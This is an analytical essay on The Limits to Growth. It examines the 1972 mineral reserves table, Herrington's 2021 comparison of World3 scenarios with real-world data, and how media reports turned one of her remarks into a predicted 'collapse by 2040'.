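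There is still good reason to make conditional forecasts. The 1972 book extends the economic growth of the 1960s to estimate incomes in the ten most populous countries in 2000, then says that these values will almost certainly not come true. It argues that anyone who rejects such an extrapolation is assuming that some rate will change, and ought to say which one, by how much and when. In its commentary on the book, the Club of Rome's executive committee also said that it wanted to warn of crises while people could still prevent them, and that it would be only too happy if the assessment proved too gloomy.

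### The table of mineral reserves

The figures that did most to give the book a reputation for failed predictions come from a table of 19 minerals and fuels in an earlier chapter, not from World3. The table, based mainly on US Bureau of Mines data, lists each material's known reserves and how many years they would last. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found, or expect to find soon, and can extract at a profit with current methods. Turner pointed out that reserves are always smaller than the total amount in the ground, and that estimates of them tend to grow as people discover more and improve their techniques.

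The simplest measure in the table is the static index, reserves divided by current annual use. Chromium had reserves of 775 million tons and annual use of 1.85 million tons, so its static index was about 420 years. Meadows and colleagues considered this misleading because use was growing, so they calculated an exponential index, which assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate.

Suppose that annual use is *C* today and grows continuously at a rate *r*. After *t* years it is *C* × e^(*rt*), and the total used over *y* years is *C* × (e^(*ry*) − 1) ÷ *r*. The reserves run out when this total equals *s* × *C*, where *s* is the static index. *C* cancels out, which leaves e^(*ry*) = *rs* + 1, and therefore

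*y* = ln(*rs* + 1) ÷ *r*

For chromium, *r* is 0.026 and *s* is 420, so *rs* + 1 is 11.92. Its natural logarithm is 2.478, and dividing by 0.026 gives about 95 years. With five times the reserves, *s* becomes 2,100 and the result is about 154 years. For petroleum, with a static index of 31 years and growth of 3.9%, *rs* + 1 is 2.209 and the reserves last about 20 years.

| Resource | Annual growth in use | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | Exponential index with five times the reserves (years) |
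|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Natural gas | 4.7% | 38 | 22 | 49 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |

The table shows how exponential growth in use limits the benefit of larger reserves. Multiplying the reserves by five adds at most ln(5) ÷ *r* years, where *r* is the annual growth rate of use. That limit is 62 years for chromium and 41 for petroleum. Coal has more than five times the static index of chromium but lasts only 16 years longer, because its use was growing faster.

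### Did the book forecast that resources would run out by 2000?

Ten of the 19 exponential indices are 30 years or less. Counting from 1970, those ten end by 2000, six of them by 1990. If the count starts at the book's publication in 1972, gold would run out in 1981, petroleum in 1992 and copper in 1993. The economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross reviewed the book in *The New York Times* in April 1972 and accused it of predicting the imminent end of irreplaceable resources. Ronald Bailey, George Goodman and others made similar criticisms in the 1990s, when many of the dates had passed. Some environmental groups had also read the table as a forecast and used it to argue for conservation.

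Turner found scientific journals, textbooks, newspapers and websites claiming that the book had predicted depletion and collapse by the end of the twentieth century. He called the claim false because growth continues into the early decades of the twenty-first century in the standard run and in nearly all the others. The exceptions are presumably runs in which people stop growth deliberately, which is not a collapse. Turner is right that the book did not forecast a world collapse by 2000, and anyone who says it did has confused the table with the model.

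The critics have a better case on individual resources. The book called the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the then-current rate of growth. The section on resources opens with a warning from a US government report that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century, even at higher prices. The authors added that prices had already begun to rise for the resources with the shortest static indices, such as mercury and lead. Some defenders have wrongly written that the book contains not a single word about a limit to any specific resource by 2000.

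On the other hand, *The Limits to Growth* stated its assumption about growth and included a column with five times the reserves. It also said that real supply would depend on much more complicated factors than either index could express, such as ore grades, prices, technology and substitutes. Its detailed simulation gave chromium 125 years rather than 95. Its conclusion was more cautious than the table, predicting that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially. That date is still decades away.

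However, the table's figures failed as depletion dates. Even with five times the reserves, eight of the 19 materials, including gold, copper, natural gas and petroleum, were due to run out by 2026. Slower growth in demand explains only a little of this. If oil use had grown by 1.5% a year instead of 3.9%, the 1970 reserves would have lasted about 25 years rather than 20. The main reason is that companies kept adding to the reserves. Since 1970 the world has burned more than twice the 455 billion barrels in the table, yet known oil reserves are larger now than they were then.

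Earlier false alarms can make later warnings look foolish too. In a critical reassessment of the book, Nordhaus, Stavins and Weitzman (1992) compared those alarms to crying wolf, but added that this "does not mean that the woods are safe".

The table's failure weakens the case for one of World3's assumptions, but it does not directly refute the model, which uses a single stock of resources and none of the 19 separate figures. Meadows and colleagues called their 250-year supply optimistic and cited the table's static indices as proof. Only coal and chromium have an index above 250 years, so the assumption looked generous in 1972. But the indices are based on reserves, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much people could eventually extract, so they cannot show that 250 years was generous. Some readers of a draft of the book made much the same objection, saying that undiscovered stocks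 could be far larger than the model assumed. The Club of Rome's committee answered that new discoveries would only postpone the shortage, though it conceded that a few extra decades might give people time to find remedies.

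## How did the 2021 study compare the model with the world?

Herrington wanted to know whether the world was still following business as usual, as Turner had found, and whether it could still switch to a path that avoids collapse. She plotted real-world data for ten variables beside four World3-03 scenarios, measured the gaps, and counted how often each scenario came closest. Most of the data lay within 20% of all four scenarios. BAU2 and CT came closest most often, mainly because recent trends in population, births and industrial output were close to those in the two scenarios.

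### The scenarios and the data

BAU, BAU2, CT and SW are scenarios 1, 2, 6 and 9 of the 2004 book. Herrington added BAU2, which Turner's comparisons had not included, because fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the 1972 standard run assumed. Jørgen Randers, one of the model's original authors, had argued in 2000 that pollution, especially by greenhouse gases, would therefore end growth before scarcity did. Herrington treated the pollution crisis in BAU2 as a rough equivalent of climate change. In *The Limits to Growth model*, Herrington (2022) also explained that she chose the four scenarios because they match stories people already tell about the future. For example, BAU represents the belief that growth can go on forever, and CT the belief that inventions will overcome any environmental limit.

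Statistical offices count people, births and deaths, so these three variables need no proxy. Herrington chose proxies, sometimes more than one, for "persistent pollution" and "services per person" because nobody measures them in the form that World3 uses.

| Variable | Real-world data | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of people | Direct measure |
| Fertility | Births per 1,000 people | Direct measure |
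| Mortality | Deaths per 1,000 people | Direct measure |
| Food per person | Calories available per person per day | Covers the whole food supply |
| Industrial output per person | Index of industrial production | Covers manufacturing, mining and energy, but not shops or professional services |
| | Investment in fixed assets such as machinery, roads and buildings | These assets help a society grow food and provide services |
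| Services per person | Education Index, based on years of schooling | "Services" in World3 means education and health |
| | Spending on education and on health, each as a share of GDP | A falling share would reveal resources moving away from services, as they do in the model's collapses |
| Persistent pollution | Carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air above its 1900 level | Affects the whole world, harms health and farming, and has accurate records |
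| | Discarded plastic | Lasts a long time, turns up almost everywhere and may harm health |
| Non-renewable resources | Share of the original coal, oil and gas still in the ground | Assumes that the three fuels can replace one another |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | The model's authors based the variable on it |
| Ecological footprint | Published Ecological Footprint | The model's authors based the variable on it |

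Most of the figures came from United Nations agencies and the World Bank, and their quality varies. Herrington noted in her thesis that two official population series differ by only about 0.5%, whereas the UN's food agency warns that its data are weak for some products and regions. The food series also ended in 2013, so in the thesis she compared its last value with the model's value for 2015.

The resource proxy needed the most assumptions. Herrington started with experts' estimates of how much fossil fuel was in the ground in 1900 and subtracted each year's production. She used two sets of estimates, each with a high and a low figure, which gave four series. The article left out a fifth series from the thesis, which covered 21 metals and fitted all four scenarios.

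The two spending proxies for services are shares of GDP, while the model's variable is an amount per person. If incomes double and health care keeps the same share, each person gets twice as much health care, but the proxy does not change. The two proxies can therefore understate the growth of services.

### How the series were put on the same scale

Many of the series were in different units from the model. Herrington multiplied each one by a constant so that it matched the model's value in 1990, the year to which the authors had last recalibrated World3. For example, if industrial output per person were $400 in the model in 1990 and an industrial index stood at 80 that year, she would multiply every value of the index by five. This makes the two lines meet in 1990 whatever the true level was, so the comparison can only test how the variable changed after that.

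Herrington adjusted two series differently. The 2004 book reported that welfare in World3 was very close to the UN's Human Development Index for 1999, but the UN has since changed its method and revised the earlier figures. Herrington therefore multiplied the current index by 1.106 to match the model's value in 2000. She multiplied the ecological footprint by 1.17 to match the model between 1990 and 2000, because the footprint's publishers had also revised their calculation.

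For CO2, she first subtracted the 1900 concentration of 297 parts per million, because pollution in the scenarios is zero in that year, so a reading of 407 parts per million becomes 110. She did not rescale the resource series, which already run from 1 (nothing used) to 0 (nothing left).

### How the study measured the gaps

Herrington took her measures from Turner's 2008 paper. The first has two parts, both calculated for the last year of data. If that year is 2015, they are

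value difference = (model 2015 − data 2015) ÷ data 2015

rate-of-change difference = (change in model 2010–2015 − change in data 2010–2015) ÷ change in data 2010–2015

The second measure, the normalized root mean square difference (NRMSD), covers the whole period at five-year steps. For the six points from 1990 to 2015 it is

NRMSD = √(sum of (model − data)² ÷ 6) ÷ (sum of data ÷ 6)

This measure is the typical gap between the model and the data, divided by the average of the data. Squaring the gaps stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out and gives large ones extra weight.

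If an observed series rises by 4 every five years, from 100 in 1990 to 120 in 2015, and the model's series rises by 6, from 100 to 130, the value difference in 2015 is 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%. The rate-of-change difference is (6 − 4) ÷ 4, or 50%. The gaps between the two series at the six dates are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their squares add up to 220. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives about 6.1, and dividing that by the observed average of 110 gives an NRMSD of 5.5%.

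Herrington accepted a value difference of up to 20%, a rate-of-change difference of up to 50% and an NRMSD of up to 20%, the same limits Turner used. She chose them because global data are rarely accurate to better than 10% and many of the variables combine several things. She meant the limits to supplement a look at the graphs, not to be applied as strictly as a test of statistical significance. These limits are fairly generous for variables that change slowly. In the example, the model grows 50% faster than the data for 25 years and still meets all three limits.

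The rate-of-change difference has the opposite problem, because it can be large when the values are close but the data barely move. If the observed series rises from 100 to 101 in the last five years and the model's rises from 100 to 103, the values differ by only 2%, but the rate-of-change difference is (3 − 1) ÷ 1, or 200%. If they rise to 121 and 123 instead, the gap is still 2 points, but the rate-of-change difference is 2 ÷ 21, or about 10%. The small denominator causes the large percentage, not an inflated numerator as the article claims.

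A difference of 0% means the model and the data are changing at the same rate. Between 0% and −100%, the model is changing in the same direction as the data but more slowly. At −100% it has stopped changing, and below that it is moving in the opposite direction to the data.

### Results

The table gives the published results in percent. The second column shows the lowest and highest value differences across the four scenarios, and the other columns show the rate-of-change difference for each scenario. A positive value difference means the model's value was too high.

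| Variable | Value difference | Rate: BAU | Rate: BAU2 | Rate: CT | Rate: SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −11 to −5 | −42 | −28 | −25 | −52 |
| Fertility | −22 to −10 | 55 | −4 | −3 | −61 |
| Mortality | 6 to 15 | −12 | −6 | −7 | −9 |
| Food per person | −15 to −10 | −342 | −279 | −193 | −275 |
| Industrial output per person (two series) | −11 to 13 | −107; −90 | −64; 5 | −62; 8 | −108; −95 |
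| Services per person (three series) | 5 to 22 | −7; −5; 33 | 57; 85; 97 | 57; 86; 97 | 22; 32; 68 |
| Pollution: plastic | −20 to −19 | −14 | −14 | −14 | −8 |
| Pollution: CO2 | 64 to 68 | 68 | 73 | 69 | 78 |
| Resources (four series) | −15 to 16 | 12; 55; 121; 179 | 12; 55; 121; 179 | 7; 50; 113; 166 | −3; 39; 97; 143 |
| Welfare | −4 to −1 | −152 | −62 | −40 | −67 |
| Ecological footprint | 13 to 19 | 593 | 940 | 841 | 247 |

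Nearly all the differences between the model's values and the observed data were within 20%. Apart from CO2, the only larger differences were in the Stabilized World (SW) scenario, where the birth rate was 22% too low and one services series was 22% too high. The normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD) was no more than 20% for every variable except pollution.

By the end of the data, the real world had more people, more births, more food per person, fewer deaths and a smaller ecological footprint than any of the four scenarios.

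The article does not label its two pollution figures, but Herrington wrote in the thesis that plastic was within range on the first measure and CO2 was outside it. The model's pollution was about two thirds too high compared with CO2. The excess of CO2 over its 1900 level roughly doubled between 1990 and 2018, while pollution in the model roughly tripled. Herrington did not think this made BAU2 too pessimistic. Pollution in that scenario causes a collapse only after it rises off the top of the graph, and she argued that a much smaller rise in CO2 would be enough to cause a crisis in reality.

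The rates of change fit much less well than the values. When a series is nearly flat, a small difference in its rate of change becomes a large percentage. The clearest example is the footprint, which grew between 3.5 and 10 times as fast in the scenarios as in the data, although the values differ by less than 20%. Herrington gave the same explanation for welfare and, to a lesser extent, for food, services and resources.

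For food, the small denominator explains only part of the miss, because it can exaggerate the gap between model and data but cannot make them move in opposite directions. All four figures are below −100%, which means food per person was already falling in every scenario while the real supply was still rising. In BAU it fell about 2.4 times as fast as the real supply rose. Herrington acknowledged in the thesis that the data showed no sign of the modelled decline, but pointed to UN figures showing that the number of undernourished people had been rising since 2015. She suggested that the problem lay in how the world distributes its food, which World3 does not represent.

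Industrial output separated the scenarios better. By the end of the comparison, output per person had almost stopped growing in BAU and in SW, where people limit it on purpose, while real output was still growing. Output was also growing in BAU2 and CT, at close to the real rate measured by one proxy but less than half the rate measured by the other.

The resource figures are puzzling because they are identical for BAU and BAU2. Herrington attributes this to both scenarios setting the 1900 stock to 1 and differing only in its size. But using the same amount should remove a smaller share of a larger stock. For example, using 250 units leaves 75% of a stock of 1,000 but 87.5% of a stock of 2,000. The two curves should therefore have separated well before 2019. If the shared figures are BAU's, a corrected BAU2 would deplete resources about half as fast and fall within the 50% range on all four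 series. If they are BAU2's, a corrected BAU would deplete resources about twice as fast and miss the range on all four. In either case, BAU2 would probably have fit better on the variable that most directly distinguishes the two scenarios.

### How the tally came out

Herrington compared the scenarios by counting the variables for which each was the closest fit. To count, a scenario also needed at least one proxy within range on both measures. If scenarios fitted about equally well, the variable counted for each of them. If every scenario failed on at least one measure, the variable counted for none.

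The totals were 4 for BAU, 6 for BAU2, 7 for CT and 3 for SW, and 2 variables counted toward no scenario. The article does not list the variables behind each total, but the following assignment reproduces all five totals and fits the published figures. It also agrees with the thesis's description of every variable except mortality.

| Variable | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
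| Population | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Fertility | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Mortality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Food per person | | | | | 1 |
| Industrial output per person | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Services per person | 1 | | | | |
| Pollution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Resources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Welfare | | | 1 | | |
| Ecological footprint | | | | | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **6** | **7** | **3** | **2** |

Twelve of the 22 counts come from mortality, pollution and resources, which counted for every scenario and so don't affect the ranking. Without them, the totals are 1 for BAU, 3 for BAU2, 4 for CT and 0 for SW. The ranking therefore depends on the other five variables, and BAU2 and CT tied on three of them.

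CT's lead over BAU2 comes entirely from welfare. All four scenarios were within 4% of the Human Development Index in value, but only CT counted as a close match, because its rate of change differed from the index's by 40%, below the 50% limit. The differences for BAU2 and SW were 62% and 67%. Herrington pointed out that one more year of data could bring both below 50%, which would tie BAU2 with CT.

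Services was the only variable for which BAU alone fit the data most closely. In the thesis, Herrington took this as a sign of inequality. Industry was growing as in the more prosperous scenarios, but education and health care were not keeping up, perhaps because the gains went to a small part of the population or to other uses such as extracting resources. For two of the three data series, the use of GDP shares may explain the result more simply, since it favours the scenario in which services grow most slowly. It does not explain the third, the Education Index, which was also closest to BAU.

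The thesis reported the same totals, although several of the underlying figures were different. Its table puts mortality, food and the footprint out of range for all four scenarios, so three variables should have counted for no scenario, rather than two. Both industrial series also exceeded the 50% limit in every scenario. Herrington still counted BAU2 and CT as fitting, explaining that their deviations of 64% and 62% on one series were only slightly too large. She did not make the same allowance for BAU2 on welfare, where the deviation was 66%. In the published table, mortality is well within range and one industrial series fits BAU2 and CT closely, so the same totals follow without these exceptions. The change may have come from matching the years more exactly, since the thesis used model output at five-year steps and the article mentions output for every half-year.

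### The comparison with the 1972 version

Herrington's result might have differed from Turner's because she used a different version of the model. To check this, in her thesis she repeated the comparison with the 1972 version of World3 and the three scenarios Turner had used, which left out BAU2, welfare and the footprint.

| Closest fits, 1972 version | BAU | CT | SW | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
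| Turner (2014) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Herrington, data available in 2019 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

BAU had lost its clear lead even with the old model, so the switch to World3-03 cannot be the only reason for the new result. CT's one-variable lead is also uncertain. When the stated ranges are applied strictly to the thesis's table, neither scenario fits more than two variables. CT's count of four includes near misses for mortality, where its value was 21% too low, and fertility, where its rate of change was off by 55%. BAU's count also includes a near miss, for plastic.

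The 1972 scenarios were also much further from the data than the 2004 scenarios. In CT, services per person were 60% to 111% above the data, and industrial output was 66% to 107% above. In SW, population was 36% below the data. The 1972 scenarios had diverged so far from each other by 2000, when the spending data begin, that Herrington had to scale the spending data to a level between them.

BAU fitted the data better in its 2004 version than in its 1972 version, but according to Herrington, BAU2 and CT fitted better still in the newer comparison. She recommended World3-03 for future comparisons, which makes sense because it was calibrated to more recent data.

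### What Herrington concluded

Herrington thought the overall fit reflected well on World3, and she wrote in her 2022 paper that no other twentieth-century model seemed to have forecast so accurately over several decades. Her conclusions about the future rest on two scenarios, BAU2 and CT, which the data could not yet distinguish.

Herrington considered CT's assumptions very optimistic. The scenario has technology improving by 4% a year, which should have put pollution emissions 10% below their 2000 level by 2020 and should put them 48% below it by 2040, but real CO2 emissions were still rising. She did not rule CT out on these grounds, and noted that a believer in technology could point to past inventions that overturned expectations. She also thought that CT and BAU2 could not be averaged to get a forecast, because World3 is not linear. Her guess, given only in the thesis, was that both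 scenarios would come true for different people. The rich could pay for the technology and live through something like CT, while the poor would bear most of the pollution crisis in BAU2.

SW was the closest fit least often, but many of its values were still near the data. Herrington concluded that the world could still move towards this scenario by giving up growth as its main goal, but that the time to do so was quickly running out.

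Herrington placed the end of growth within three decades in her thesis, within two in her summary for the Club of Rome, and "within the next decade or so" in the published article. All three estimates rest on the same two scenarios, and she left open whether growth would be followed by the collapse in BAU2 or the milder decline in CT.

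## Where does the date 2040 come from?

The date comes from a remark Herrington made to Vice in July 2021, not from her article. She said that the BAU2 scenario shows a steep decline setting in around 2040. That is a fair reading of BAU2, but her data fitted CT about equally well, and CT does not end in collapse. Many later reports gave the year without mentioning the scenario, and several credited the date to MIT.

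### From the article to the interview

In her article, Herrington mentioned 2040 only once, as the year by which CT's technology should have roughly halved pollution emissions. The only date she gave for a sharp decline was around 2030, in the BAU scenario, which was no longer among the closest fits. She wrote that growth would halt within a decade or so in BAU2 and CT.

The year 2040 is also missing from her summary for the Club of Rome. She wrote it in 2020, and the Club posted it on 26 July 2021, when news sites were already reporting a collapse in 2040. She again put the BAU collapse at about 2030 but gave no year for BAU2, writing only that harvests and health plummet "after some breakpoint".

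The remark to Vice does not contradict the article, because a halt in growth and a steep decline are separate events. In BAU2, growth stops by about 2030 and the steep decline begins roughly ten years later.

Vice's story included most of the qualifications. It described a collapse by around 2040 as the worst case, explained that CT's decline begins at about the same time but does not become a collapse, and quoted Herrington's conclusion that World3 leaves the outcome open. The headline was much stronger, stating that MIT had predicted in 1972 that society would collapse and that "New Research Shows We're on Schedule."

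The BAU2 and CT scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so data that closely match one up to then also closely match the other. The phrase "on schedule" misleadingly suggests a single outcome.

### How the claim changed as it spread

By 15 July, the political blog Hot Air had reposted the start of Vice's story under the headline *We're still on schedule for social collapse this century* (2021). The headline kept the words "on schedule" and did not mention that there was more than one scenario.

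The technology site Futurism added the date. Robitzki's article there, *MIT Prediction of Civilization Collapse Appears to Be on Track*, opened by saying that new research "validates" a 1972 prediction of utter collapse within two decades. The 1972 conclusions made no such prediction, since their deadline was a hundred years away. Robitzki also blamed the extraction and overuse of resources, although pollution causes the collapse in BAU2. Readers could correct the opening from later in the article, where he quoted Herrington's remark about BAU2 in full, along with her explanation that collapse doesn't mean extinction.

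Later that month, Herrington gave an interview to The Guardian. Futurism covered it under the headline *Researcher Stands by Prediction of 2040 Civilization Collapse*, which presented the date as her own forecast. The line below it added that, according to her, nothing was inevitable.

Fox News did not mention Herrington. Its report described newly released research from MIT and added that a 1972 study had reached similar conclusions, so viewers would have thought that MIT had studied the question twice, half a century apart, and got the same answer. There was only one MIT model, which Herrington, who was outside MIT, had compared with data. A second, independent model would have been much stronger evidence than a check on the first. The programme's guest, the author Douglas Murray, replied that "futurology" never survives its first encounter with the future. Herrington had not given a fixed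 date for the end of civilisation, though Murray's objection would have been reasonable if she had.

The most consequential error is in Live Science's *Society is right on track for a global collapse*, which quotes Herrington as writing that "[The BAU] and CT scenarios show a halt in growth". Her sentence begins "BAU2 and CT scenarios". The square brackets show that someone changed the wording on purpose, perhaps to avoid an unfamiliar abbreviation, but BAU and BAU2 are different scenarios. The change makes the study appear to confirm the scenario Turner had favoured, when its main new result was that BAU no longer fitted best. It also changes the cause of the crisis from pollution to a shortage of resources.

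Live Science then dated the peak in BAU to the 2040s, which is too late for BAU but about right for BAU2. It also described the decline in CT as "a sudden collapse of industrial society", whereas Herrington had called it moderate. Her central uncertainty was whether a collapse would follow, and that uncertainty would disappear if both of the scenarios closest to her data ended in collapse.

A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article on the book also lists the date among the study's findings, stating that without major changes, growth will peak and then rapidly decline by around 2040. It does not mention the second scenario.

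One older source for a date near 2040 is the back cover of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Florenitus (2026), in *Less of Us*, a blog post attacking the book, quotes the cover's warning of a collapse "possibly within as little as 70 years". Counting from 1972, that makes 2042 the earliest date for a collapse, not the expected one. The cover's warning was stronger than the book's, which referred to a hundred years. None of the news reports above cites the cover, so the match with 2040 is probably a coincidence. Still, people who remember the book as warning of a collapse around 2040 may be correctly remembering its cover.

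### When the 2004 scenarios turn down

Some dates in the table below come from the synopsis of the 2004 book by Meadows and colleagues, and others from Herrington's descriptions of the graphs. The entries for the 2010s are inferred from the rate-of-change figures in Herrington's article. For example, real welfare was rising in those years and the difference for BAU was −152%, so welfare in BAU must have been falling.

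| Scenario | Industrial output | Food per person | Human welfare | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAU | Output per person level by the late 2010s; decline under way before 2030 | Falling by the mid-2010s | Falling by the late 2010s; steep fall from about 2030 | Peaks about 2030 at just over 7 billion |
| BAU2 | Growth ends between about 2030 and 2040; steep fall from about 2040 | Falling by the mid-2010s | Still rising in the late 2010s; growth ends by about 2030 | Probably peaks around 2040, at 7.5 to 8.3 billion |
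| CT | Gradual decline from about 2040 | Falling by the mid-2010s | Still rising in the late 2010s; later declines to about its 2000 level by 2100 | Stable at just under 8 billion by 2100 |
| SW | Output per person levels off around 2020, by choice | Falling by the mid-2010s, but later recovers | Still rising in the late 2010s; stays high | Levels off at nearly 8 billion |

The synopsis gives no year for BAU2. Meadows and colleagues wrote only that industry can grow 20 years longer than in BAU. Output per person levels off in the late 2010s in BAU, which points to the late 2030s for BAU2.

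Another run in the 2004 book supports this estimate. It also has doubled resources, but couples limit themselves to two children from 2002. Industrial output and population both peak in 2040, with population at 7.5 billion. According to the synopsis, the two-child policy lowers peak population by less than 10%, so the peak without it is at most 7.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 8.3 billion. Smaller families also let industry grow faster, so the dates in BAU2 may differ, but they should be close.

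Wolfram's description of BAU2 puts the end of industrial growth in BAU at around 2040, which would move the end of growth in BAU2 to about 2060. This conflicts with the authors' own account, in which industrial decline makes population peak around 2030, so industry in BAU must turn down before then.

The best-supported version of the 2040 claim is that industrial output falls from around 2040 in both of the closest-fitting scenarios, BAU2 and CT. The two differ in how steep the fall is. Herrington acknowledged that the slope of a decline has no predictive value, but still treated BAU2 as a clear collapse and CT as a possible soft landing. That distinction makes sense as a description of the two runs, but as a forecast it depends on the part of the graph that the model's own authors trusted least.

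### How precise are these dates?

World3 produces a value for every half-year, but Herrington noted that the 1972 team did not consider changes over less than five years significant. The curves can therefore be read only to within about five years, so "around 2040" means the late 2030s or early 2040s.

The book's graphs also draw each variable on its own scale to fit them all in one picture. Only the rise and fall of each line matters, and the points where lines cross have no meaning. In her thesis, Herrington also warned against reading amounts from the graphs. Someone who expected the world to follow the CT scenario, for example, could not conclude from its curve that living standards would drop by less than 10%. One of her reasons was that World3 does not model war, and she found it hard to imagine a long decline without conflict over resources.

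A turning date can be read accurately from the graph and still be a poor forecast, as in the food column, where the real supply had not yet turned down. The dates also change considerably with the assumptions. The larger and cheaper resources in BAU2 delay the industrial peak by 20 years. The peak came in 2015 in the 1972 standard run, while Nebel and colleagues' recalibrated version puts the main peaks between 2024 and 2030, 9 to 15 years later. These shifts are a better guide to the uncertainty than the five-year limit on reading the graph.

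The predicted split between BAU2 and CT is easier to check than the 2040 date. In 2020, Herrington expected the two scenarios to differ greatly from about 2025, so data from the second half of the 2020s should help show which is closer to reality, well before BAU2's steep decline is due.

### What Herrington has said since

After the first headlines, Herrington stressed choice rather than dates. She told The Guardian in July 2021 that her key finding was that "we still have a choice" to follow a scenario without a collapse. To Vice, she cited the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines to show that people can respond quickly to a global threat. At the World Economic Forum in 2020, she had argued for "agrowth", a policy of pursuing other economic goals whether or not the economy grows.

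Herrington (2022) presented the comparison again in a paper for Earth4All, a project on how to provide a fair future for everyone within the planet's limits. Her book *Five Insights for Avoiding Global Collapse*, published the same year, treats collapse as avoidable, as its title indicates.

In November 2022, after leaving KPMG for the energy-technology company Schneider Electric, Herrington gave a talk at the University of Cambridge titled *I did a data comparison on the world model that predicted collapse*. The abstract gives a different date from the one in the headlines. It says *The Limits to Growth* concluded in 1972 that business as usual would lead to collapse this century, "with the decline setting in about now" (Herrington, 2022).

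"About now" fits BAU, in which welfare stops rising around 2020, but not BAU2, in which the steep decline was still almost two decades away. It also credits *The Limits to Growth* with a date that appears in the 1972 model runs but not in the book's conclusions. This is a milder form of what the news reports did, and it shows how easily even someone who knows the runs well can attach a date from one run to the whole project. The two dates are compatible if each is given with its scenario. Without the scenario names, Herrington would seem to have moved the decline forward by almost twenty years in sixteen months.

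### Is the claim still in circulation?

News sites still repeat the 2040 date and usually attribute it to MIT. Devine (2025), in *Scientists used a computer to predict exactly when society will collapse*, told LADbible readers in February that the MIT team had predicted a collapse in 2040, "around 17 years" away. Seventeen years before 2040 is 2023, so the sentence was probably copied from an older article. Devine accurately described Herrington's worst case, in which growth ends at the close of the 2020s and collapse follows about ten years later. But she presented it as separate confirmation of the MIT date, although that date came from Herrington's reading of BAU2.

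In August 2026 the Greek financial site bankingnews.gr presented the story as a new warning. The headline of *Ωρολογιακή βόμβα... το MIT προειδοποιεί* (2026) translates as "Time bomb... MIT warns" and goes on to claim that humanity is heading for collapse by 2040. The text written for sharing the article on social media describes 2040 as the year when the world will stop working and begin to die. The article kept the year but left out Herrington's explanation, given five years earlier, that collapse would not mean the end of humanity.

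Some people who take the model seriously avoid the 2040 date. In January 2026, Warm wrote in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* that World3 predicted a collapse sooner or later, but that its creators had not set out to determine exactly when.

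## Does a close fit to past data show that collapse is coming?

A close fit to past data is only weak evidence that collapse is coming. Up to 2019, World3 mostly simulates growth, and scenarios with very different endings look almost the same until then. A straight line through past population figures also came slightly closer to the actual population than the model did, although it assumes no limits. The fit is still some evidence in the model's favor, because a model that had badly misjudged the past thirty years would deserve less trust.

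World3's close fit to past data does not by itself show that the model has the causes right, or that the rest of its curve will come true. The popular argument for collapse relies on both inferences, first from the fit to the causes and then from the causes to the future.

### Different futures from the same past

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how little the data can do to separate BAU2, which collapses, from CT, which declines moderately:

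odds of BAU2 against CT after the data = odds before × (chance of these data under BAU2 ÷ chance of these data under CT)

Suppose someone initially considers the BAU2 and CT scenarios equally likely. If the observed data had a 30% chance of occurring under BAU2 and a 33% chance under CT, the probability of BAU2 falls from 50% to about 48%. Data that fit both scenarios much better would give the same result if the ratio of the two chances, 0.91, stayed the same.

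Herrington's published figures allow a rough calculation of how strongly the data favor one scenario over another. On one of her two series, industrial output per person was 7% too low in BAU2 and 6% too low in CT. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10%, about the best accuracy she expected from global data, then the data are e^(−(7² − 6²) ÷ (2 × 10²)), or 0.94, times as likely under BAU2 as under CT. Multiplying this ratio by those for population, births, deaths, food, services, welfare and the footprint gives about 0.5. This treats the errors as independent, which they are not, so it probably overstates the evidence. Even so, it lowers the probability of BAU2, the collapse scenario, only from a starting value of 50% to 34%.

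Once the scenarios diverge, much less data will be needed to tell them apart. If observed data on a single variable differed from CT by 5% and from BAU2 by 30%, the same formula would give odds of about 80 to 1 in favour of CT.

The scenarios look alike because the parts of World3 that end growth have hardly taken effect. *Beyond the Limits*, by Meadows, Meadows and Randers, describes an earlier version of BAU in which 80% of resources remained in 1990 and pollution had only just begun to rise significantly. Extraction costs stay flat until 60% of resources are left, which happens around 2011 on the book's figures. A comparison that starts in 1990 therefore mostly tests the rules for births and investment. A model could have those right and still be badly wrong about the later effects of scarcity or pollution. Refitting the model doesn't solve this problem. Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3-03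 to newer data and still got a collapse, with higher and later peaks, but their data didn't include a collapse against which to check that result.

Ivo Vegter, a columnist for the South African website Daily Friend, made a similar point in August 2021, writing that historical data alone cannot falsify a prediction of a future apocalypse. He is right about the collapse itself, but the point doesn't extend to the whole model, because past data can show that a run's growth projections are wrong, as they did for the 1972 technology run.

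SW's poor fit to the data is even weaker evidence about collapse. Herrington explained in her thesis that the data were furthest from this scenario because the world never made the changes it assumes, such as perfect birth control and a deliberate limit on industry. The poor fit confirms that people did not adopt those policies in 2002, but it is not evidence of what happens to a world without them.

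Herrington also concluded from the closeness of the scenarios that it was not yet too late to change course. This hopeful conclusion has the same weakness as the gloomy one. Pollution and population respond with long delays, so two runs can look alike in 2019 even if it is already too late to switch from one to the other. In *Beyond the Limits*, Meadows and colleagues reported that delaying their sustainable policies by twenty years, from 1995 to 2015, made a collapse unavoidable. SW starts its policies in 2002. Testing whether a later start would still work requires a new run of the model, which Herrington did not do.

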